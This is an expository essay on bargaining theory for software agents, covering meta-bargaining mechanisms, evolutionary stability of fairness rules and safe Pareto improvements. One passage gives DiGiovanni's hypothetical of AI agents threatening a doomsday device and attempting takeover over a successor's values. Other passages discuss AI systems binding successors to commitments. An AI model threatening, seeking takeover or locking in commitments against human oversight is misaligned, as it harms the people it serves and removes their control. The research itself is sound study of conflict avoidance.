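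A public coin would make this simpler. In each round, the coin picks one player to propose its target, and the responder joins in just often enough to hold the proposer's average payoff to what the responder considers fair. When player 1 proposes the alternating schedule, player 2 joins in two thirds of the time, which gives (2, 1). When player 2 proposes Stravinsky, player 1 joins in three quarters of the time, which gives (1.5, 1.5). Overall, the players average (1.75, 1.25). Each gets 0.25 less than in Armstrong's solution, but more than the 1 it would get if both stuck to their schedules without punishing. Exaggerating also lowers a player's own payoff. If player 1 switched to the utilitarian rule, its average would fall to 1.5.

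The designers would still have to build in the same coin and use it the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) develops a related idea using programs that renegotiate, and shows that the players need not coordinate on one specific improvement.

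## Bargaining over the bargaining rule

Two designers who disagree about fairness might still accept a procedure for settling the disagreement. In *meta-bargaining*, each player submits a bargaining rule, and a *mechanism* turns the two rules into a single outcome. Software agents could exchange their rules before the first round, run the mechanism and then play the schedule for the resulting outcome. The designers know how the mechanism works, so they may submit a rule because it gets them a better outcome, even if they don't believe it is fair.

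### Capping each player at its own claim

Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with introducing the idea that players may bring different notions of fairness to the same bargaining problem. His procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), has three steps:

1. Apply both rules to the feasible payoffs. Each player claims what its own rule gives it.
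2. Remove every outcome that gives a player more than it claimed.
3. Apply both rules to the smaller set, and repeat.

A player can hardly object to the second step, because it loses only outcomes that give it more than the outcome it called fair. If the claims never become compatible, even in the limit, the players get their disagreement payoffs.

In the clash from the earlier sections, player 1 submits the Nash rule and claims 3, while player 2 submits the egalitarian rule and claims 2. The caps remove only the outcomes in which player 1 gets more than 3, so (3, 1.5) and (2, 2) both remain. Both rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they still recommend these outcomes, and further rounds of capping change nothing. The claims are incompatible because 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, and the Pareto-optimal edge allows only 6. The players get (0, 0), as if they had punished each other forever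 with single actions.

### Which rules the theorem covers

Van Damme's theorem doesn't apply to this clash because it covers only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, impartiality, scale invariance and *risk sensitivity*, which means that a player never does worse when its partner becomes more risk-averse. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules are not scale invariant, so his players can't submit them. In the running game, his players can't disagree, because the first three conditions fix the target at (3, 1.5).

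Van Damme proved that, among the rules he admits, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining game. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting another of those rules.

The Nash rule is an equilibrium because player 1 cannot get more than its Nash payoff when player 2 submits the rule. Player 2's claim stays the same as long as the Nash outcome remains in the set. If player 1 claims more than its Nash payoff, the claims become compatible only when it lowers its claim to that payoff. If player 1 claims less, it can get no more than it claimed.

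This reasoning uses only independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it also works for the egalitarian and utilitarian rules. If van Damme's players could submit those too, the running game would have at least three equilibria, one for each rule, with both players submitting that rule. Only the Nash rule in his class satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because, as Nash proved, no other rule combines it with the first three conditions. A designer who rejects scale invariance has no reason to accept the theorem as an argument for the Nash rule.

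### A disagreement that capping resolves

The procedure does better when one of the rules responds to the caps. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does, because it depends on the most each player could get. For example, in the earlier version of the game in which meeting at Bach is worth (6, 1), the Nash target is (5, 1.25) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky target is about (4.29, 1.43). Each player submits the rule it prefers, so player 1 submits the Nash rule and player 2 submits the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

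| Round | Player 1 claims | Player 2 claims | Kalai-Smorodinsky recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.43 | (4.29, 1.43) |
| 2 | 5 | 1.33 | (4.67, 1.33) |
| 3 | 5 | 1.29 | (4.84, 1.29) |
| 4 | 5 | 1.27 | (4.92, 1.27) |
| Limit | 5 | 1.25 | (5, 1.25) |

In round 1, player 1 could get at most 6 and player 2 at most 2, a ratio of 3 to 1. The caps lower these maximums to 5 and 1.43, which raises the ratio to 3.5 to 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives player 2 only 1.33, which becomes its next cap. Each round removes roughly half of the remaining disagreement, with player 2 making all the concessions.

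With the same numbers, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is not an equilibrium. If both players submit it, player 1 gets 4.29, but it can get 5 by switching to the Nash rule.

If the players swap rules, each claims less than the other would allow it. Player 1 claims 4.29 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and player 2 claims 1.25 under the Nash rule. These claims are compatible, and after one round of capping both rules recommend (4.29, 1.25). But player 1 could have had 5 without reducing player 2's payoff, so the procedure wastes 0.71 a round. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) criticises the mechanism for failing to guarantee Pareto optimality and proposes a modified version that supports the same conclusions and has some further desirable properties.

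Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the other restriction by letting players submit any bargaining rule. The result still favours the Nash rule, for any number of players. Van Damme's list of admissible rules excluded the egalitarian and utilitarian rules in advance. Trockel allows them, so the design of his mechanism has to favour the Nash rule over them.

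### Raising the floor or averaging

A mechanism can also start from what the players already agree on. If one rule gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and the other gives it 2, the players agree that it should get at least 2. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure that improves the disagreement point at each stage, so that it converges to the Pareto frontier.

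Suppose the new disagreement point gives each player the smaller of the two payoffs that the rules recommend for it. For the Nash and egalitarian rules in the running game, this raises the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (2, 1.5). From there, the Nash rule recommends (2.5, 1.75) and the egalitarian rule about (2.33, 1.83), so the next disagreement point is about (2.33, 1.75). Repeating this step converges to (2.4, 1.8), a Pareto-optimal compromise in which the players play Bach in one round out of five. Under capping, the same two rules would have produced (0, 0).

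This compromise is easy to exploit because the procedure favors whichever rule concedes least. If player 1 submits the utilitarian rule instead, the first disagreement point is (2, 1). The utilitarian rule still recommends (4, 1), so it never gives player 2 more than its floor of 1. The egalitarian rule keeps giving player 1 a little more than its floor, which rises from 2 to 2.67, then to 3.11, and eventually to 4. Player 1's payoff rises from 2.4 to 4, and player 2's falls from 1.8 to 1.

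Averaging the recommendations has a similar weakness. The average of (3, 1.5) and (2, 2) is (2.5, 1.75), which is Pareto optimal and looks fair. But player 1 can submit a rule that always picks Bach, which moves the average to (3, 1.5). Naeve-Steinweg (1997) proves in *The Averaging Mechanism* that each player in her step-by-step mechanism has a unique dominant strategy, which is to submit the rule that gives it as much as possible. The outcome is then the *discrete Raiffa solution*, which takes the midpoint between the two players' favourite outcomes, treats it as the new disagreement point if it is not Pareto optimal, and repeats until it is. In the running game, the first midpoint is (3, 1.5), which is already Pareto optimal.

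That outcome is good, and the players reach it without risking a clash. However, the rules they submit no longer reflect what they consider fair. The mechanism has in effect replaced both designers' fairness rules with Raiffa's.

### The disagreement returns one level up

Economists have found mechanisms that support several of the competing rules. Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is an equilibrium in every game. His version is not Pareto optimal either, and Naeve-Steinweg fixed this in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2002) without changing which rule the mechanism supports. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), she also modified Chun's mechanism so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game.

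| Mechanism | Rule it supports | Target in the running game | Target if Bach is worth (6,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's, and Trockel's | Nash | (3, 1.5) | (5, 1.25) |
| Chun's, and Naeve-Steinweg's repair of it | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (4.29, 1.43) |
| Naeve-Steinweg's other change to Chun's | Egalitarian | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

A designer who wants the egalitarian outcome can therefore argue for the mechanism in the last row, and a designer who wants the Nash outcome can argue for van Damme's. In the version with (6, 1), player 1's payoff ranges from 2 to 5 depending on the mechanism, so the designers have as much to argue about as they did when choosing a rule. If each builds a different mechanism into its agent, the agents can reach different outcomes even after exchanging their rules.

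Small procedural details can decide which bargaining outcome the players reach. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a single mechanism in which players make claims, may revise them, and can press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. It produces the Nash outcome if players can't revise their claims and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome if they can revise them freely.

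In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), Echenique and Núñez propose a new compromise rule and a mechanism to implement it, in which two players take turns offering each other sets of outcomes to choose from. In *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995) characterise their mechanism by the axioms it satisfies. Economists originally defended the bargaining rules in the same way, and two designers could disagree about the axioms for mechanisms too.

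Designers who favor different bargaining rules could toss a coin between them or split the difference. The philosopher Justin Bruner considers both options in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (2018) and rejects them for his purposes, because he wants to explain how norms of division emerge, and an even coin or an even split already assumes one. Designers don't need to explain where norms come from, so they can use a coin if they both accept it. But they could still disagree about its odds, as with the random draw between shared rules.

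### What people do when they choose the rules

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, tested whether people notice which rule a mechanism favours. In their bankruptcy-like problem, three claimants are owed 49, 46 and 5, but there is only 20 to divide. Each of 300 students played one claimant and repeatedly chose one of three rules. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, up to their claim. The proportional rule divides the money in proportion to the claims. The equal-losses rule makes everyone lose the same amount, except that nobody receives less than zero.

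If the three students chose different rules, one of these procedures settled the matter:

| What the procedure does when the rules disagree | Rule it leads to | Awards | Games that ended there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps each claim at the most that any chosen rule awards it, and repeats | Equal awards | 7.5, 7.5, 5 | 96–97% |
| Pays out half the money in proportion to the claims, and repeats with the rest | Proportional | 9.8, 9.2, 1 | 98% |
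| Pays each claimant the least that any chosen rule awards it, and repeats with the rest | Equal losses | 11.5, 8.5, 0 | 96–97% |

The capping procedure closely resembles van Damme's and favours the smallest claimant. If that claimant chooses equal awards and the others choose the proportional rule, the first round of caps reduces the claims to 9.8, 9.2 and 5. The proportional rule then awards the smallest claimant about 4.2 instead of 1, and another round raises this to 4.8. In each procedure, one claimant can force its favourite outcome by choosing the right rule, and the students in that position usually did so. The procedure almost completely determined the result, whatever the students thought was fair.

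A fourth game gave no claimant this power. A rule counted only if a majority chose it, and anyone who chose a different rule paid a small penalty. Agreeing on any of the three rules was an equilibrium, much like the competing targets of the running game. In the last ten rounds, all three students agreed on the proportional rule in 89% of games when the experimenters described the problem as a bankruptcy, and in 66% when they showed only tables of payoffs. Groups almost never agreed on either of the other rules.

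The students settled on the proportional rule without a mechanism that favoured it. It was best for the middle claimant and second best for the other two, who gradually gave up their own favourites. In a separate questionnaire, most of the 164 students who answered as impartial arbitrators also chose it. People with a shared sense of what is obvious may therefore never need to bargain over the rule. However, these groups needed many rounds of practice and had only three rules to choose from.

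### Leaving the choice to evolution

Imitation might settle which bargaining rule agents use if no argument can. Bruner studies a large population whose members each use one rule and meet in pairs to divide resources. Rules with higher payoffs spread. Each member is equally likely to be player 1 or player 2, so a rule's success depends on its average payoff over the two roles. In the running game, two utilitarians average 2.5 each, two followers of the Nash rule 2.25, and two egalitarians 2.

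Write π(s, t) for the average payoff of rule s against rule t. A rule s is *neutrally stable* if, for every alternative t,

π(s, s) ≥ π(t, s), and if these are equal, π(s, t) ≥ π(t, t).

In other words, a few newcomers with rule t can't do better than the natives. If the second inequality is strict, the newcomers die out, and s is *evolutionarily stable*.

Bruner first assumes that players with conflicting rules get the disagreement payoffs. Every rule he considers is then at least neutrally stable. In the running game, a lone utilitarian among egalitarians gets 0 while the egalitarians get 2, so utilitarians can't spread from small numbers even though a population of them would earn more. If a share p of the population is utilitarian and the rest is egalitarian, utilitarians earn 2.5p and egalitarians earn 2(1 − p). Utilitarians therefore take over if p starts above 4/9, and egalitarians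 do if it starts below.

Then he lets players with conflicting rules use a capping procedure. It differs slightly from van Damme's, because it caps each player at the larger of its two recommended payoffs, whichever rule recommended it. For the running game, the average payoffs are:

| Payoff to | Against utilitarian | Against Nash | Against egalitarian | Against Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
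| Utilitarian | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Nash | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

The caps don't affect the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, so agents following any two of them still end with nothing. Agents following the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule always move to their partner's target, which helps them invade other populations. An egalitarian earns 2 whether it meets another egalitarian or a Kalai-Smorodinsky agent. A Kalai-Smorodinsky agent also earns 2 against an egalitarian but averages 2.25 against another of its kind, so these agents spread through an egalitarian population.

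Once followers of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule have taken over, utilitarians can enter, because a utilitarian averages 2.5 against them while they average only 2.25 among themselves. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cannot then return. A newcomer who follows it does as well against utilitarians as utilitarians do against each other, but two such newcomers do worse together. The population can thus move from the egalitarian rule to the utilitarian one in two steps, but not directly.

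In the running game, the Nash rule resists invasion for longer. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same target there, so its followers do as well as Nash followers in a Nash population and can spread only by chance. Once more than 90% of the population follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, utilitarians start to do better than both. Bruner shows that in some other games the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has an advantage and invades the Nash population too.

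More generally, he proves that the utilitarian rule is neutrally stable for every mixture of bargaining problems, and that none of the other three is. The stability proof uses two facts. A rule that ignores removed alternatives either agrees with the utilitarian target or gets nothing against utilitarians. A rule that gives way gets the utilitarian payoff against them, but can't average more than that against agents using the same rule, because no rule produces a larger total than the utilitarian one.

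Bruner finds the same pattern without any capping. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described people who divide gains by what is, for two players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They do this only with partners who do the same, and otherwise act in their own interest. When such a person meets a utilitarian who never yields, it is in their interest to accept the utilitarian outcome, because they would otherwise get nothing. Utilitarians with sincere principles can therefore undermine a community of such people, as can the egoists Gauthier mainly worried about.

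### What the utilitarian result depends on

Bruner treats payoffs as amounts of a divisible resource. He needs a common unit because some of the rules compare one player's gains with the other's, while others exclude such comparisons. But this choice also gives the utilitarian rule its advantage, because a rule spreads if its followers get more of the resource on average over the two roles, and the utilitarian rule by definition maximises the total.

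If the payoffs are utilities, the result depends on the units used for each player. If we double player 2's payoffs, as in the earlier example, every Pareto-optimal division has the same total, and the utilitarian rule no longer has an advantage. The result is therefore most relevant when both players care about the same thing, such as money, and designers copy the agents that earn the most of it.

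The assumption that roles and rules are independent matters just as much. Bruner acknowledges that it may not hold, because people who support utilitarian arrangements may tend to have a bargaining advantage. An agent that works for one owner may always be player 2, and then it doesn't benefit from the utilitarian rule's high average. Suppose that every agent follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the players average (3, 1.5). A designer for player 2 can raise that player's payoff to 2 by switching to the egalitarian rule, and a designer for player 1 can raise that player's payoff to 4 by switching to the utilitarian one. If both switch, their agents no longer respond to the caps, and the payoffs return to (0, 0).

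## Keeping the demands and reducing the cost of failure

All the remedies so far ask at least one designer to give up a rule, some payoff or a say in the procedure. Designers who refuse can still agree to make a clash less damaging. Player 1's agent keeps demanding an average of 3 and player 2's keeps demanding 2, but when the demands conflict, the players get something better than (0, 0).

An ordinary compromise helps only if each player expects to do better with it than without it. If player 1 expects player 2 to give in, a compromise at (2.5, 1.75) looks like a loss to player 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar summary, *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), adds that players may hide what they expect to bargain better. A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this problem because it leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever would otherwise have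 happened.

### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example of two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and cannot predict what its commission will do. Each country is always better off raising an army, so by default both do. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

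The parliaments can instead forbid armies, so that a country sends only its leader to make its demand. They also instruct the commissions to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war, perhaps by paying them accordingly.

| | With armies | Leaders only, as the commissions must value it | Leaders only, real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
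| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same decision in the first two columns, so they should make the same demands in both. The only change is that the real result of a clash is better.

The commissions need the instruction to treat a clash as a war. If they acted on the real payoffs, each would do better by demanding whatever the other did, so both would always demand and get 1. That would be worse for the first country if the threat of war would have made its rival back down, because the first country would then have got 2. Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that kept its army could invade one that had none.

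In Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach when their instructions are to play the game Γ. A modified game Γˢ may remove actions and change the payoffs that the representatives pursue. It is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u gives the original players' real payoffs and the inequality holds for each of them. No one has to estimate how likely a war is. The proof for the desert needs only two assumptions: representatives ignore actions that are always worse than another, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and units.

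### Surrogate goals and a broader definition

The idea originally concerned threats. Oesterheld proposed *surrogate goals* in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

A designer gives an agent a surrogate goal by making it care about something that does not matter to the designer. The agent then concedes to threats against the surrogate as often as it would to equally credible threats against its real goal. If the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, it will prefer that threat. Threats that are carried out then do less harm, and neither side has a reason to change its demands much.

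DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center's plans in 2026, gives a broader definition. Let **p** be the pair of programs the agents would otherwise use, and let **f** be a rule that turns any such pair into a new one. Then **f** is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every **p** in some set P, both agents do at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**.

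Oesterheld and Conitzer's version corresponds to one choice of P, in which the original game is fixed and only the representatives' way of playing it is unknown. Oesterheld pointed out a problem with this version: an arrangement can be better than the default for everyone and still be worse than some third arrangement, so it is unclear why the players should choose it. A rule that improves on *any* pair of programs would solve this problem, because it could be applied to the third arrangement too.

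### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such rules from *renegotiation programs*. Two designers submit programs at the same time, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes the designer's usual demands, and a renegotiation function, which assigns each wasteful outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. It runs as follows:

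1. **Check the partner.** If the partner's program does not renegotiate, run the default program against it and stop.
2. **Work out the default outcome.** Calculate what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. **Compare replacements.** Look up what each program's renegotiation function assigns to that outcome.
4. **If they match,** play one's own part of the replacement.
5. **If they differ,** play one's own part of the default outcome.

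In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B negotiate over whose values a more powerful successor will have. A's default program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's default program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so the default outcome is that B's program triggers the device.

Suppose both designers put these defaults inside renegotiation programs. In step 1, each program finds that the other renegotiates. In step 2, each calculates that the defaults lead to the doomsday device. In step 3, both functions replace that outcome with "both attempt to take over, without any doomsday device". The replacements match, so in step 4 both agents attempt to take over without the device.

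A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. The improvement is modest because they still fight, but both prefer a fight to the device. If B's program had met one that did not renegotiate, it would still have demanded 80% and would have kept the threat.

### Choosing a fallback for the running game

In the running game, each default program is a complete strategy for the repeated game. If both agents punish a first violation by playing a single action forever, the default outcome is (0, 0), as before. The designers can agree on any feasible pair of average payoffs as a fallback.

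A Pareto-optimal fallback can encourage players to insist on their own demands. Player 1 would get 2 by accepting player 2's demand, and player 2 would get 1.5 by accepting player 1's. If the fallback pays a player more than accepting would, a player who expects the other to insist does better by insisting too.

| Fallback | Player 1, compared with accepting (2, 2) | Player 2, compared with accepting (3, 1.5) |
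|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 less | 1.5 less |
| (2, 1) | the same | 0.5 less |
| (2, 1.5) | the same | the same |
| (2.4, 1.8) | 0.4 more | 0.3 more |

The best fallback that does not reward insisting in this way is therefore (2, 1.5), which is also Armstrong's solution and fits Yudkowsky's principle.

### When a designer would choose to renegotiate

A change that benefits both players if both make it may still be a mistake for one designer acting alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask what each designer would choose given its own beliefs about the partner's program. Those beliefs can be wrong, so the programs can still clash even if both designers choose sensibly.

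Suppose player 1's designer is considering whether to wrap its default program in a renegotiation program with (2, 1.5) as the fallback. If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, or assigns a different fallback, player 1's agent runs its default and the outcome is the same as before. If the fallbacks match, player 1 gets 2 instead of 0. The change can help player 1 and never hurts, so the designer has a reason to make it whatever probabilities it gives to the three cases.

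This argument assumes that player 2's program does not respond to the wrapper itself. A program that demanded more from any partner willing to renegotiate would put that partner at a disadvantage. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that designers rule this out and that they renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way. Under these assumptions, they prove that designers will always be willing to use *some* renegotiation program.

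### Offering a set of fallbacks

Two renegotiating agents can still disagree about the fallback. If player 1's program proposes (3, 1.5) and player 2's proposes (2, 2), the proposals don't match and the players get (0, 0). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. They suggest that a player can accept any improvement the others demand, if no further safe improvement on it is possible. Such a player still gains from avoiding the conflict. But if every player is this compliant, someone still has to make a proposal.

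DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a *set* of acceptable fallbacks instead. If the sets overlap, a *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

Suppose player 1's program accepts any improvement on (0, 0) that gives player 2 at most 1.5, and player 2's program accepts any that gives player 1 at most 2. Both programs then accept every improvement within both limits, and the best of these for both players is (2, 1.5). The designers did not have to name the same fallback in advance. Each program also accepts its own player's full demand, so player 1 would still get (3, 1.5) with a partner that accepts it.

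Adding an outcome to a set can lower a player's own payoff. Suppose the programs would otherwise settle on (3, 0.9), and player 1's designer adds (2, 1) to guard against a worse result. If player 2's set contains both outcomes, the selection function might now pick (2, 1), which reduces player 1's payoff from 3 to 2. For this reason, the programs choose their sets after reading each other's code, and player 1's program adds (2, 1) only against programs with which player 1 would otherwise get less than 2.

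The designers also need to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that designers have no reason to fight over which one, because a designer who dislikes the function can get the same result by changing its program's set. Choosing the function is therefore a pure coordination problem, like choosing which concert comes first. Designers who never communicate could still choose different functions.

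### The guaranteed payoff

According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, the players can count on the *Pareto meet minimum*, a term that follows the economist Matthew Rabin. It gives each player the lowest payoff that player receives in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the running game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie between (2, 2) and (4, 1). Player 1's lowest payoff there is 2 and player 2's is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1).

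This calculation uses the whole Pareto-optimal edge, not just the part between the two demands. The demands are (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), so the lowest payoffs between them are 2 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. DiGiovanni's agenda describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. Here that would guarantee player 2 at least 1.5, but the theorem guarantees only 1. The two guarantees are the same if player 1 demands Bach every time.

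To reach the guarantee, each program adds outcomes to its set. When the default outcome is (0, 0), player 1's program adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2's program adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 1. The only outcome both programs add is (2, 1). The players can produce it with the three-round pattern, which is much better than never meeting, even though it looked absurd as a cooperative target.

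Player 1's additions seem safe for it. If player 2's program accepts none of them, nothing changes, and if it accepts one, player 1 gets at least 2 instead of 0. The additions also give player 2 no more than its worst Pareto-optimal payoff, so they should not encourage it to hold out. By the theorem, both players get at least the Pareto meet minimum if their designers have suitable beliefs and add these outcomes whenever doing so does not make them worse off.

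The guarantee can be weak. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give an example in which two countries can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50. Any division is Pareto-optimal, including one that gives a country nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). Each country is guaranteed to avoid the war but may get none of the territory.

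Repeating the renegotiation may not help much. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that even if both players gain in every round, they can end up barely above the minimum. This happens when each player makes only tiny concessions because it expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round.

### Cheaper failure and higher demands

The most serious objection is that people take more risks when they are insured. The flexible agents from earlier show how much this can matter. When two insistent players got (0, 0), each insisted a third of the time in the mixed equilibrium, for expected payoffs of 8/3 and 4/3. Replacing (0, 0) with (2, 1) gives this game:

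| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

With the fallback, insisting gives a player the same payoff as being flexible when the partner insists, and a higher payoff when the partner is flexible. If both designers therefore insist, they get (2, 1), which is a quarter less for each than in the mixed equilibrium without the fallback. The fallback improves the result for every fixed pair of choices, but it also changes what the designers choose. A slightly worse fallback of (1.8, 0.9) does not solve this, because each player still insists five times out of six in the mixed equilibrium.

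DiGiovanni replies that an agent should renegotiate only with partners that would make the same demands if the agent refused to renegotiate. Under this condition, which he calls *participation independence*, the agent does not weaken its position by taking part. The condition holds automatically when designers submit programs independently and the programs keep their default demands.

But the insistent designers above meet this condition too. Each fixes its demand before learning whether its partner will renegotiate, and demands more because it expects most partners will. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, rules this out by requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner would not renegotiate. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not its partner renegotiates, but would have demanded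 50% if it had known the partner would not.

The agenda leaves open which condition agents should require of each other. Participation independence is enough to show that a single agent loses nothing by renegotiating with a given partner but, as the table shows, not that everyone gains once designers expect renegotiation to be common.

### A flaw in the argument about beliefs

The guarantee also depends on the belief that a partner will not respond to the added outcomes by offering less. Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the argument for this belief, and Macé and colleagues now acknowledge the problem at the top of their article.

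Suppose player 2's program would accept (3, 1.5) because it might otherwise get 0. If player 1's program then guarantees player 2 at least 1, player 2 risks only 0.5 by holding out for (2, 2). Player 2's program might therefore stop accepting (3, 1.5), and the guarantee would leave player 1 worse off.

The proposed fix is to add the outcomes only if the partner does not offer less because of them. A partner who held out would then lose the insurance. The article calls this promising but uncertain. In the agenda, DiGiovanni says it looks straightforward but still needs a formal check.

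An agent might also demand more from every partner that uses safe Pareto improvements. Reading all of a partner's code could allow the partner to exploit the reader, so a cautious agent may check only whether its partner uses these improvements. The theorem assumes that agents do not raise their demands on this basis.

### Commitments made at different times

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each designer commits without being able to influence the other's choice. The agenda describes how commitments can go wrong when nobody can verify them immediately. For example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same, so the successors' demands add up to 120%.

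Promising to withdraw a demand if the other side has made an incompatible one may not help, because a partner that learned of the promise could demand more and wait for the withdrawal. Each system may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally. This is Schelling's problem of the committed buyer and seller, and it remains even when the systems can make conditional commitments. Renegotiation would reduce the damage only if the systems built it into their successors before committing them.

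An agent that moves first might also announce its commitment in order to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more careful checking. Macé and colleagues add that each agent must treat its own choice as negligible evidence about the other's, or ignore that evidence. Two copies of the same model might have good reason to do neither.

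The theory also requires agents to verify how a partner would have acted in situations that never arise. Otherwise player 1 can't tell whether player 2 demanded 2 all along or raised its demand in response to the offer to renegotiate. Surrogate goals may be easier to check, since a partner might need to verify only that the designer changed the agent's goal and then let it bargain. But surrogate goals arguably work only if the designer adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

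Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. A developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, in the Center's agenda (DiGiovanni, 2026), outlines how to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. According to the agenda, anecdotal evidence suggests that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of background.

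### Agents that cannot read each other's code

A renegotiation program reads its partner's code to calculate the default outcome, but agents in a repeated game can wait for the clash to happen. The agents described earlier that switch to a six-round pattern worth (2, 1.5) after a first violation already do this. They lose one round to the clash, or about 4% of their discounted payoff at γ = 0.96. Both (2, 1.5) and (2, 1) exceed the minimax values of 4/3 and 2/3, so the usual threat of punishment can enforce either fallback without a court or shared code.

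Agents that can exchange messages could also announce their acceptable fallbacks before the first round and calculate the overlap. They would still need the same selection function and the same schedule for the result. An agent that sees only moves would also have to tell a clash of targets from ordinary cheating, because a partner could profit from cheating if the agent responded with a generous fallback.

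Showing that the fallback has not changed one's demands is much harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do, so that courts or reputation can enforce them. Before the real game, the players play a *token game*. They promise what they will do in the real game for each combination of tokens, then each writes down a token and they reveal them together. The players choose their own tokens and know the real payoffs, so nobody has to trust an agent to treat a harmless clash as a war.

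For the players to choose tokens as they would have chosen real moves, the token game has to preserve their incentives. Each player's new payoff must equal m times the old one plus b, with m positive and the same two numbers for every outcome. In the running game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) are both Pareto-optimal, so neither can change without hurting someone. For player 1, this means that

4m + b = 4 and 2m + b = 2, so m = 1 and b = 0.

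The same holds for player 2, so a missed meeting must still be worth (0, 0), and no token game can safely improve on the running game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this impossibility for every two-player game in which at least two different Pareto-optimal payoff pairs could result by default. This includes any clash in which each player might have given in to the other's Pareto-optimal target.

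Payments between the players make an improvement possible, but a lopsided one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give conditions under which such payments help. Applied to the running game, these conditions allow an improvement only for player 1. This is the largest one:

| Tokens | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
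|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Meet at Bach |
| Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Meet at Bach; player 1 pays player 2 one unit |
| Different | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Meet at Stravinsky half the time; player 2 pays player 1 one unit |

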